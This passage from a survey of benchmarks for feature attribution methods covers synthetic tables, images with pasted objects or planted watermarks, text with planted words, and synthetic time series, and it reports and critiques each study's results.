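Other measures in the same library ranked other methods first. One, monotonicity, checks whether columns added in order of their scores have steadily changing effects on the output. The best method scored 0.56 and random numbers scored 0.53, so this measure barely separated the methods.

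The library can also imitate real data. Liu and colleagues simulated wines by copying the correlations among the 11 columns of a wine-quality dataset, then assigned them ratings using the real wines. For a decision tree trained on the simulated wines, SHAPR again had the highest correlation with the Shapley values, 0.95. On a removal test that retrains the model, SHAPR scored 0.55, below the 0.70 for random scores.

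A 2026 rerun makes the earlier ranking look fragile. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, SHAP and its own method on three of the library's tasks, using a residual network designed for tables. On the linear task, all three methods had correlations of 0.88 or 0.89 with the Shapley values. On the step-function task, LIME reached 0.82 and SHAP 0.67. On the curved task, no method scored above 0.13, compared with 0.07 for random numbers.

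The two studies probably differ in more than the network, so their results don't establish that SHAP works on one kind of network and fails on another. Both report a measure called faithfulness, but random scores got 0.002 on it in 2021 and 0.56 in 2026, so the studies cannot have computed it in the same way. The rerun does show that a high score on XAI-Bench applies to a particular model and implementation, and may not hold if either changes.

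Hammer and colleagues' own method is for networks that output an explanation with each prediction. For each row, the network outputs one weight per column, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the columns plus an intercept. Such a network can predict perfectly with misleading weights. If the true rule is y = x1 + 3x2, then for the row (2, 4) the weights 7 and 0 give the correct answer, 14, just as 1 and 3 do. During training, the researchers penalize the network when a row's weights don't also predict the network's output at nearby points.

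One test of the penalty used 2,000 rows with the rule y = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 plus a little noise. In the one row examined, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90. The network without the penalty gave both columns weights within 0.01 of zero, while the network with it gave 0.66 and 0.91. The two networks had nearly identical prediction errors. On XAI-Bench, the method's clearest advantage was on a measure of how well the weights describe small changes in the output, which is close to what the penalty trains the network to do.

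### Two important columns among thousands

The tasks so far have few irrelevant columns, but genetic data may have millions of columns and only a few hundred patients. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for such data in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* and had no method of their own to promote. Each table has 1,000 rows, and the number of columns doubles from run to run until it reaches 2,048. In four of the five tasks, every column holds independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Because the columns are independent, none can be a suppressor, which is a column that helps only by cancelling noise in another.

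In the RING task, the outcome is positive when the point (x0, x1) lies in a ring around the centre of the square:

| √((x0 − 0.5)² + (x1 − 0.5)²) − 0.35 | ≤ 0.1151

In the XOR task, a row is positive when exactly one of x0 and x1 is above 0.5. In a third task, a row is positive if it meets either kind of condition, with separate columns for each. A fourth task adds a third condition, based on the sum of two more columns. The thresholds keep positive and negative rows equally common.

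The researchers trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and applied ten attribution methods to it. They averaged the absolute attribution scores over held-out rows to get one ranking per data table. They also tested feature selection methods, which look for useful columns in a dataset and need not explain any particular model. The results table gives precision at k in percent, where k is the number of important columns, averaged over all data table sizes. Its last row is calculated from the numbers of columns.

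| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attribution methods on the network | 24 to 27 | 52 to 55 | 33 to 36 | 55 to 56 |
| Random forest's own importance scores | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |
| TreeSHAP on the random forest | 100 | 40 | 82 | 78 |
| mRMR | 100 | 13 | 82 | 75 |
| LassoNet | 35 | 82 | 45 | 64 |
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for it. The mRMR method selects columns that share information with the outcome but not with one another. LassoNet is a neural network that learns to ignore most of its inputs. Every average includes the smallest table, which has no noise columns, so any method scores 100% on it.

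Passemiers and colleagues conclude that attribution methods for neural networks are far from reliable when a few important columns sit among many irrelevant ones. Their evidence supports this as a warning to someone who wants to find the important columns in a dataset, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the attributions describe the network. On RING tables with more than 32 columns, every model except the random forest predicted the outcome about as well as a coin flip. A network that has not found the ring does not use the ring's two columns in any useful way, so an accurate attribution should not single them out.

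Shapley values found 24% of the important columns on RING when computed for the network and all of them when computed for the random forest, so their success depends on the model they explain. The ten methods applied to the network also differ from one another by only a few points, as expected if the network is what limits them. The researchers acknowledge this dependence, which an experimenter can avoid by writing the model by hand.

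On XOR data, the ranking of the methods reverses for a similar reason. A decision tree splits on one column at a time, choosing the split that best separates the outcomes. Splitting on either XOR column alone doesn't separate them, so the tree is no more likely to choose that column than a decoy. A neural network can combine both columns from the start.

In the fifth task, a causal graph generates the columns, and there are two defensible ways to label the important ones. The first counts only the seven columns that cause the outcome, directly or through other columns. The second also counts columns that correlate with the outcome only through a shared cause, for a total of 81. TreeSHAP did best under both definitions, but it ranked only 29% of the seven causal columns in its top seven, and no method was especially good at distinguishing causes from correlates.

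The journal version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024), changed the network's settings. The scores shifted somewhat, with the plain gradient rising from 26% to 32% on RING, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The paper also added 11 real datasets. Because these lack labels for individual columns, the researchers trained a random forest on each method's selected columns and measured its accuracy. Random forests had the best average rank as selectors, though scoring with a random forest may favour them. mRMR, which was among the best methods on the synthetic tables, ranked near the bottom on the real datasets.

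### Graded labels for each row

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, offers a controlled benchmark in which the labels record how much each column contributed in each row. Every table has 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. Each class has a formula, and after the addition of some noise the class with the highest value wins. The linear task uses five columns with random weights. The other two use these formulas:

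- Sparse: sin(x0) + x1² for class 0, x2x3 + x4 for class 1, and cos(x0 + x1) + x3² for class 2.
- Interaction: x0x1 + x2 for class 0, x3x4 + x5 for class 1, and x0x3 + x1x4 for class 2.

A column's true contribution is the slope of the class formula with respect to that column, times the column's distance from its mean. The benchmark takes the absolute values of the contributions and rescales them to sum to 1. For example, if a class 0 row in the interaction task has x0 = 1, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and the column means are zero, the slopes are 2, 1 and 1. The contributions are then 2, 2 and 1, or 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after rescaling.

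Katakam proposes AGOP-IxG, which takes the gradient for one row and multiplies it by a matrix that summarises the gradients of all training rows. This strengthens directions in which the network often responds and removes those in which it rarely does. The method then multiplies the result by each column's distance from its mean to get the scores. The comparison used a network with four hidden layers, averaged results over four random seeds, and counted only rows that the network classified correctly. Noise mass is the share of attribution mass outside the label, so lower is better.

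| Method | Linear: Spearman | Linear: noise mass | Sparse: Spearman | Sparse: noise mass | Interaction: Spearman | Interaction: noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

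AGOP-IxG leads in every column, though only narrowly over SHAP in rank correlation on the sparse task. In rank correlation, LIME is second on the linear task but last on the other two. LIME uses linear fits, which suit a linear rule best, so a benchmark with only linear tasks would have overstated its performance.

The correlations are closer to the maximum than they look. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 columns have a true contribution of exactly zero, so they tie for last place. A method that orders the five important columns perfectly but gives the others tiny, unequal scores gets a Spearman correlation of only 0.76 under the usual treatment of ties. Compared with 0.76, 0.71 is a very good result.

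One objection to the labels is that the linear ones use only the winning class's formula, even though a class wins by having a higher value than the other two. If the other tasks follow the same rule, x3, x4 and x5 count as contributing nothing in the class 0 example above, although changing any of them could make class 1 win. An attribution that correctly credited them with affecting the outcome would therefore lose points.

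SHAP's noise mass of 0.41 and 0.50 could partly reflect the network's actual use of irrelevant columns. Katakam reports that the network reached 100% accuracy on its training rows in the sparse and interaction tasks but only about 85% on new rows, and attributes the gap to random noise in the class labels. A network that gets every noisy training label right has memorised some of that noise, and it may have used the irrelevant columns to do so. AGOP-IxG's filter suppresses columns that matter little across the training set, which moves its scores towards the ground-truth importance labels whether or not the network used those columns in the row being explained.

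Katakam also ran a removal test with retraining on two real datasets, income and credit-card default. The five methods scored nearly the same. AGOP-IxG ranked last on the income data and third on the credit-card data. Katakam attributes this to the test using average rankings, while the method aims to explain single rows.

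## How are important inputs planted in images and text?

An experimenter can identify the important features in a synthetic table from the formula that generated it, but photographs have no such formula. Many evaluations instead treat the pixels inside the named object's outline as the important ones, but the network may rely on the background, as in the earlier example of a bird recognised by the trees behind it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek) cites earlier findings that image classifiers miss a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape with no sheep.

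Experimenters can get around this by editing the picture or text, so that they know more about what the network must have used.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced BAM, a dataset made by pasting cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions in photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has 10 kinds of object, 10 kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination, so the object doesn't help predict the scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

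| Test images | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. The object's pixels therefore matter far more to the object network than to the scene network. This is a label for relative importance, since it doesn't say how much the pixels matter to either network. Yang and Kim derive three measures from comparisons of this kind:

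- **Model contrast** is the average attribution inside the object's region for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network.
- **Input dependence** is the share of images in which the scene network's attribution for a region is lower when the object covers it than when the original scene is visible. Random regions give about 50%.
- **Input independence** uses a dog whose pixels the researchers adjusted until adding it barely changed a network's output. The measure is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

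Grad-CAM, a class activation map that uses gradients as weights, did well on all three measures. The plain gradient did well on the last two but had a low model contrast. In over 80% of images, most other methods gave the ineffective dog much more attribution than the scene it covered. Yang and Kim suggest that some methods do this because they multiply the gradient by the input, so a clearly visible object shows up in the map whether or not it affects the output.

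Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance by degrees, by adding a dog to every image in anywhere from one to all ten scene classes. The dog is a strong clue when it appears only in bamboo forests and becomes useless when it appears in every class. To check this, they removed the dog from bamboo-forest images, and they report that the loss of accuracy generally shrinks as the dog becomes more common. However, the loss seems to drop abruptly, from between 14 and 21 percentage points with the dog in up to six classes to within 2 points of zero with seven or more. The series therefore separates important from unimportant dogs well but offers little basis for ranking the cases in between.

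Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and colleagues raise two objections to BAM in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. First, the networks were not trained on images of objects on plain grey, so a fall in accuracy on such images may be partly due to their unfamiliarity. Second, the scene pixels around a pasted dog trace its outline, so a network could recognise the dog from pixels that count as background.

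### Labels that only a planted feature can predict

A planted feature may be obvious to people and still go unused, because the network can reach the same accuracy with something else in the image. Zhou and colleagues remove that alternative by making the original image a poor guide to the label. For two classes, such as two species of bird, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
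2. Work out the best possible accuracy without a planted feature. Even a classifier that always knows the species can only bet that the label was kept, which is right with probability r, or that it was flipped, which is right with probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy is at most max(r, 1 − r).
3. Edit the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to the positive ones only.
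4. Train a network on the result. If its expected accuracy is above the bound, it must be using the edit.
5. Label as important every pixel that any of the possible edits could have changed.

The last step covers a case that earlier benchmarks overlooked. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could identify negative images by the missing watermark at the top, and an attribution to that empty strip would be correct. The ground-truth label therefore has to include both strips in every image.

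A network could also exceed the bound by chance on a small test set, with a probability that can be calculated from the binomial distribution. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the probability that a network gets at least 190 right without using the edit is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

The value of r determines how much we can infer about which features a network uses. At r = 0.8, a network with 95% accuracy must use the watermark, but it may also use the bird. At r = 0.5, the bird carries no information about the label, so nearly all the attribution should fall inside the edited region.

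Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on similar-looking pairs of species with r = 0.5. The edits were a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noisy pixels. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of attribution mass inside the edited region. None of the five methods came consistently close to the expected 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the edited regions covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have averaged about 40%.

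Most methods detected a watermark more easily than its absence. The researchers suggest that the network defaults to the negative class unless it detects the watermark. LIME and similar methods can hide a watermark but are unlikely to create one. An attribution may therefore mislead people about why a network made a negative prediction.

The attributions also failed to follow changes in what the network used. As accuracy rose during training, the network had to rely more on the edit, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently. In another experiment, the researchers varied r from 0.5 to 1 and used Shapley values to calculate the edit's minimum share of the attribution. At r = 0.8, a perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the edit, at most 0.8 with the bird alone and 0.5 with neither. The edit therefore adds 0.5 to accuracy if it is added first and at least 0.2 if it is added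 after the bird. The average is at least 0.35 of the total gain of 0.5, or 70%. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but its scores followed this pattern only for watermarks.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) applies a similar idea to methods that score concepts instead of pixels. It plants a shortcut in photographs of faces and everyday scenes at four rates. As the networks' accuracy on clean images falls, scores for the real concepts should fall too. For one method, PCBM, the average size of the scores had a correlation of −0.84 with clean accuracy on faces, when it should have been positive. PCBM's scores rose sharply when every training image had the shortcut, while clean accuracy fell sharply.

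### Attention and rationales

Zhou and colleagues used the same procedure on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these articles could predict the label, and the networks reached over 97% accuracy.

The first test used attention weights, which sum to 1 over the words of a review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half did not. When the informative articles came in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, while the uninformative ones received 12.6%.

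These results are strong evidence against reading this network's attention weights as importance scores. They are weaker evidence about where the network got its information, because it applies attention only after a recurrent layer has mixed each word with its neighbours. Attention to a neighbouring word may therefore pick up information from the article.

The second test used rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those words. In the simple version, the selected words were close to the best possible choice in nearly every model. One model tended to pick the first few words of a review, but it still included some articles. In the version with informative and useless articles, the models selected almost only articles but included useless ones and missed some informative ones. This happened more with a selector trained by reinforcement learning.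 The design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but not that every selected word matters.

### Questions that pick out an object

Arras and colleagues render scenes on a computer to avoid the problem of backgrounds. Each of their 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the sphere's pixels are the label. A different question about the same image has a different label, so a method cannot do well by highlighting everything that stands out.

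The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve comparing or counting objects. The program that generates a question also computes its answer step by step, and the researchers use the objects returned at these steps as labels. For complex questions, the strictest label contains only the objects the question must single out, while a broader one contains every object returned at any step after the program loads the scene. Integrated gradients has 67% of its attribution mass inside the strict label and 87% inside the broader one.

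The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the table shows results for those answers. Precision means precision at k, where k is the number of labelled pixels. Large targets have more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass on target | Precision | Precision, large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
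| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides each neuron's score among its inputs according to their contributions. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values while going back through the network.

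Grad-CAM comes last on CLEVR-XAI, although it was among the best methods on BAM. Object size probably explains part of the difference, because Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit BAM's objects, which span a third to a half of the scene. On CLEVR-XAI, its precision rises from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target is large. The benchmarks also measure different things. BAM's model contrast measures whether the attribution changes when the network's task changes, and guided backpropagation did poorly there because it highlighted the object's edges in either case. On CLEVR-XAI, a method scores well if it highlights the edges of the right object.

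The scores also depend on settings that the researchers chose using the labels. Integrated gradients scores 0.71 for mass with the average image colour as its baseline, but 0.27 with the usual black image.

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their labels leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape. As a check, they looked at only the questions about colour, since the information needed to answer these can only be on the object. The scores barely changed, with layer-wise relevance propagation rising from 0.85 to 0.87. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the target object whatever the question. This conclusion is reasonable but somewhat circular, because the evidence comes from the attribution methods under test.

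*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* also uses its images of shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds to test label-free measures of attribution quality. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues trained four networks to about 99% accuracy on these images, with different backgrounds for training and testing. They measured how closely the maps from ten attribution methods matched the shapes, then checked which label-free measures agreed with the results. Average Drop, a popular measure, agreed least. It measures how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted regions, so a map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score.

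ARCC, a measure the researchers had designed themselves, agreed best. It combines a removal test with checks on how stable and compact the map is. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC did about as well as the removal test alone.

### Spliced documents and planted words

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) joined fragments of different newsgroup posts or restaurant and business reviews into hybrid documents, the text equivalent of pasting an object into an image. If a network assigns a hybrid to the Middle East politics group, the highest-scoring word should come from a fragment of a post in that group. They measured how often this happened, as in the pointing game.

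These documents need no human annotation, and their labels allow for clues that a person would miss. For example, the surname Kolstad appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network would probably learn to associate it with electronics, but the human annotator did not mark it. But the labels are coarse, because any word in the right fragment counts as a hit, even an irrelevant one. They are also correct only on average, since a fragment from another group may contain a word that supports the predicted class.

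The researchers' own method, LIMSSE, scored highest on this test. It resembles LIME but fits its linear model to the network's predictions for short stretches of the text, which keeps the words in order. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT were more consistent across this test and a second one, in which a network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In the second test, the verb's subject should get the highest score, even though it may be many words away.

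Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted individual words. They took film reviews and online comments, added made-up words to copies of some texts, and set the labels of those copies by one of three rules:

- **One word:** a made-up word determines the label.
- **Word in context:** the word determines the label only if a second made-up word is also present.
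- **Ordered pair:** two made-up words are present, and their order determines the label.

The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. For two-word rules, the researchers also added only one of the words to some original texts without changing their labels, so that neither word reliably predicted the label by itself.

The researchers checked that the networks had learned the rules by testing them on texts that all contained the shortcut. Networks trained on the mixed data averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. The rest of the text therefore didn't help, so the networks trained on the mixed data must have used the planted words.

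The table gives precision at k for long film reviews, where k is the number of planted words in the rule. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is a recurrent network. Reviews average about 200 words or word pieces, so random scores would give a precision of 0.01 or less.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
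| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to a single score. Taking the square root of the summed squares works very well for BERT. Taking the mean lets positive and negative values cancel out, and precision falls by more than half. Integrated gradients is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. On BERT's one-word task, its precision drops from 0.99 to 0.28 when the baseline changes from the mask token to the padding token.

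No method is best for both networks, and a method that scores perfectly with one planted word can score 0.35 with two. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

The accuracy check is also weaker for the rules with two words. Every test text contains both words, so a network could reach 100% by using only the word that identifies the class, or only the first word of an ordered pair. An explanation with a precision of 0.50 could then describe the network correctly. The extra training texts make this less likely, and LIME's precision of 0.80 on the LSTM's ordered pairs suggests that the network often used both words.

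### Tests inside language models

More recent work uses planted or known shortcuts to test attributions based on a language model's internal parts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) first finds attention heads (units that move information between words) whose output changes when a shortcut is present, then breaks down their computation into a score for each word. The paper compares how well this method, integrated gradients and LIME detect shortcut words.

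Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, score 32,768 features inside GPT-2 Small. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few active features. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ only by a known insertion or deletion of sentiment. Attributions recovered inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792, but deleted sentiment with an AUROC of only 0.520, barely above chance. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness with missing watermarks. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so these results may not carry over to newer models.

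### Are planted features too simple?

Planted features such as watermarks and made-up words are easier to define than most of what a network learns from real data. A method might find them but miss a subtle mixture of texture and shape, or a tone that runs through a whole review. Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM does not guarantee correct attributions for real images, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one, so the benchmark can at least rule methods out.

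That argument assumes that planted features are easier for the attribution method to find, but they aren't always. In the watermark study, making an edit more visible consistently helped only SHAP, and only with watermarks. Failure can also depend on the network. For example, the gradient's length finds ordered pairs in BERT but misses about half of the planted words in the LSTM. A bad score therefore rules out a method for the kind of network and settings tested, but perhaps not for others.

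Bastings and colleagues reply that real shortcuts can be just as simple. Sentiment models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Like the planted pairs, such a rating depends on several words in a particular order. Bastings and colleagues grant that other shortcuts might give different results, and their protocol starts with the developer choosing the type of shortcut to look for. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that, before applying a method to the real network, developers train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check that the method finds it.

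Both approaches work best for debugging, where the developer has some idea of what might have gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that people also want to use attributions for scientific discovery, to learn from an accurate model which unknown features matter. For that purpose, they propose planting more realistic features with generative models, for example by repainting part of an image or replacing words with plausible alternatives.

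## How are important moments labelled in synthetic time series?

A time series with several variables forms a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. The label marks individual cells as important, such as heart rate at hour 12. An attribution can therefore identify the right variable but the wrong time step, or the reverse.

### Blocks of signal in background noise

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 datasets in which each case is a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. They filled the grid using one of seven random processes, such as Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves or autoregressive series, where each value depends partly on earlier ones. They then chose a block of cells and usually added 1 to each cell in positive cases and subtracted 1 in negative cases. The network predicts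 the class from the whole series, and the cells in the block are labelled as important.

The block has ten layouts:

- **Fixed or moving:** the block sits in the middle of the grid or changes place from case to case. A normal block covers more than 35% of the cells and a small one less than 10%.
- **Rare in time:** most variables carry the signal, but only during a short window, which may also move.
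- **Rare among variables:** a few variables carry the signal for most of the series. In both rare layouts, less than 5% of the cells are important.
- **Positional:** the class depends on where the signal is, either in time or among the variables, and not on its value.

*XTSC-Bench* (2023) reuses this generator to create 60 datasets with one variable and 60 with 50 variables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turn the outlines of their birds into time series.

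Ismail and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four kinds of network: a standard LSTM, an LSTM with attention to inputs from different time steps, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. They report results only for networks with over 95% accuracy. A network this accurate must use the block, but it may use only a few of its cells. With Gaussian noise, the sum of any three cells in the block has the right sign for the class in 96% of cases, and a normal-sized block has at least 875 cells. An attribution that highlights only a few of the block's cells may therefore describe the network correctly. Attributions to background cells are harder to defend, because those cells carry no information about the class.

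### Weighting by score

To choose a cut-off, Ismail and colleagues select cells from the top of the ranking until these hold a given percentage of the total score. They prefer this to selecting a fixed number of cells, because scores fall steeply with rank. They also weight precision and recall by score:

weighted precision = score of selected important cells / score of all selected cells

weighted recall = score of selected important cells / score of all important cells

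Suppose two important cells have scores of 6 and 2, and two background cells have scores of 4 and 0. If cells are weighted by score, selecting the top two gives a precision of 6/10 and a recall of 6/8, whereas counting cells would give 1/2 for both. The weighting can make recall too high. If the second important cell had a score of 0 instead of 2, recall would be 6/6, although the method missed half of the important cells.

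The researchers also run a removal test. They replace the selected cells with new draws from the background process, which they defined, and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Replacing the cells with a value such as zero would create inputs unlike the training data, as the grey backgrounds in BAM did. Meng and colleagues cite drawing from the known process as a way to keep the data distribution consistent. It is only partly consistent, because the training data contained no blocks with some cells replaced, and a new draw in an autoregressive series may not fit the neighbouring values.

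### Right moment, wrong variable

The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did, and no method was consistently best. For the LSTM, removing the highest-scored cells lowered accuracy about as fast as removing cells in random order. For the TCN, accuracy fell most steeply with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. But in most cases the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall, so the removal test ranked the methods differently than the labels did.

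Ismail and colleagues also scored variables and time steps separately. They counted a variable as important if any of its cells in the grid was important, and applied the same rule to time steps. The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable within them.

The researchers conclude from two comparisons that attributions fail when time and variables are mixed, but they leave the mathematical reason open. In the first, they treated the grid as a picture and trained an ordinary image network, and the attributions highlighted the right cells. In the second, they fed handwritten digits to a TCN in different shapes. The maps were clear when the 784 pixels formed a single variable over 784 time steps, but harder to read with 2 variables over 392 steps or 28 over 28. The TCN may also make some real use of the background variables, in which case part of the error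 comes from the network rather than the attribution method.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer objected that six of the seven datasets in the submitted version were images with one axis treated as time. The final version has backgrounds that vary realistically over time, but it still generates each variable independently, whereas the variables in most real records are related.

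### Rescaling in two steps

Since the methods find the right time steps, Ismail and colleagues propose scoring time steps and variables separately and multiplying the two scores. Their technique, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of an existing attribution method.

Suppose a model adds variable A at hour 2, which is 3, to variable B at hour 3, which is 2. The existing method occludes one whole hour at a time and gives both variables the resulting fall in the output. Both cells therefore get 0 at hour 1, 3 at hour 2 and 2 at hour 3. Rescaling then takes three steps:

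1. Set all variables at one hour to zero, run the method again and add up the changes in its scores over the whole grid. For hour 2, two scores fall from 3 to 0, so the time relevance is 6. For hour 3 it is 4, and for hour 1 it is 0.
2. At each hour whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one variable at a time to zero and add up the changes again. At hour 2 this gives 6 for A and 0 for B. At hour 3 it gives 0 for A and 4 for B.
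3. Multiply each cell's time relevance by its variable relevance.

For the second step, the paper's text describes masking a variable at one hour, as above, but its formula masks the variable at every hour. Under the formula, A has a relevance of 6 and B has a relevance of 4 at every hour.

| Cell | Does the model use it? | Original score | Rescaled, one hour masked | Rescaled, every hour masked |
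|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hour 2 | yes | 3 | 36 | 36 |
| B, hour 2 | no | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| A, hour 3 | no | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| B, hour 3 | yes | 2 | 16 | 16 |

Masking one hour separates the used cells from the unused ones. Masking every hour ranks two unused cells above a used one, because the important variable changes over time. But on a 50-by-50 grid, masking every hour needs only 100 new attributions, compared with up to 2,550 for masking one hour.

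The next table shows results for the TCN. Average accuracy is the network's accuracy averaged over the removal test, so lower is better. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT.

| Method | Fixed block: AUPRC | Fixed block: average accuracy | Moving block: AUPRC | Moving block: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.9% | 0.225 | 95.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.0% | 0.241 | 92.9% |
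| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.3% | 0.288 | 94.1% |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 62.2% | 0.335 | 84.0% |

Rescaling improves every figure, but they remain low. If these are normal blocks, random scores should reach an AUPRC of about 0.35 or more, and only the rescaled gradient on the fixed block exceeds that. The exact baseline depends on how the researchers computed the area.

Rescaling also fails on linear models when it uses the plain gradient. Masking a cell leaves every gradient unchanged, so all the rescaled scores are zero. Neural networks aren't linear, but rescaling may still undervalue inputs whose effect is close to linear.

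### A hidden state that selects the variable

Some models update their prediction at every time step, such as a patient's risk of death each hour. For these models, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT, which scores an observation by how much of the latest change in the prediction it explains:

score = D(new prediction, previous prediction) − D(new prediction, prediction given only this observation)

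D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the last term, FIT keeps the past and the observation being scored, and draws the other current values from a generative model. If the prediction has not changed, the first term is zero and the score cannot be positive.

In the simplest task, Spike, the outcome changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three variables, so only 1 of 240 cells is important. FIT had an AUPRC of 0.87, but a form of occlusion that draws replacement values from the data had 0.93. Integrated gradients had 0.67 because gradient methods also highlighted later spikes. AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when important cells are this rare, and LIME had an AUROC of 0.93 but an AUPRC of only 0.01.

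In the State task, a hidden process switches between two states. The probability of a positive outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is variable A in one state and variable B in the other. A third variable is not in the formula. Tonekaboni and colleagues label A or B important only at the moment the state changes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, used the same task to test their method, Dynamask. Dynamask gives each cell a score between 0 and 1 and blends low-scoring cells into the average of neighbouring time steps. It then searches for the smallest set of cells that keeps the prediction nearly the same. Because the outcome depends on exactly one variable at every time step, they label 200 of the 600 cells important.

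They rescale the attributions to between 0 and 1, then score them with AUP and AUR, the areas under the curves of precision and recall as the cut-off moves across that range.

| Method | AUROC, labels at state changes | AUPRC, labels at state changes | AUP, labels at every step | AUR, labels at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.798 | 0.171 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.565 | 0.041 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
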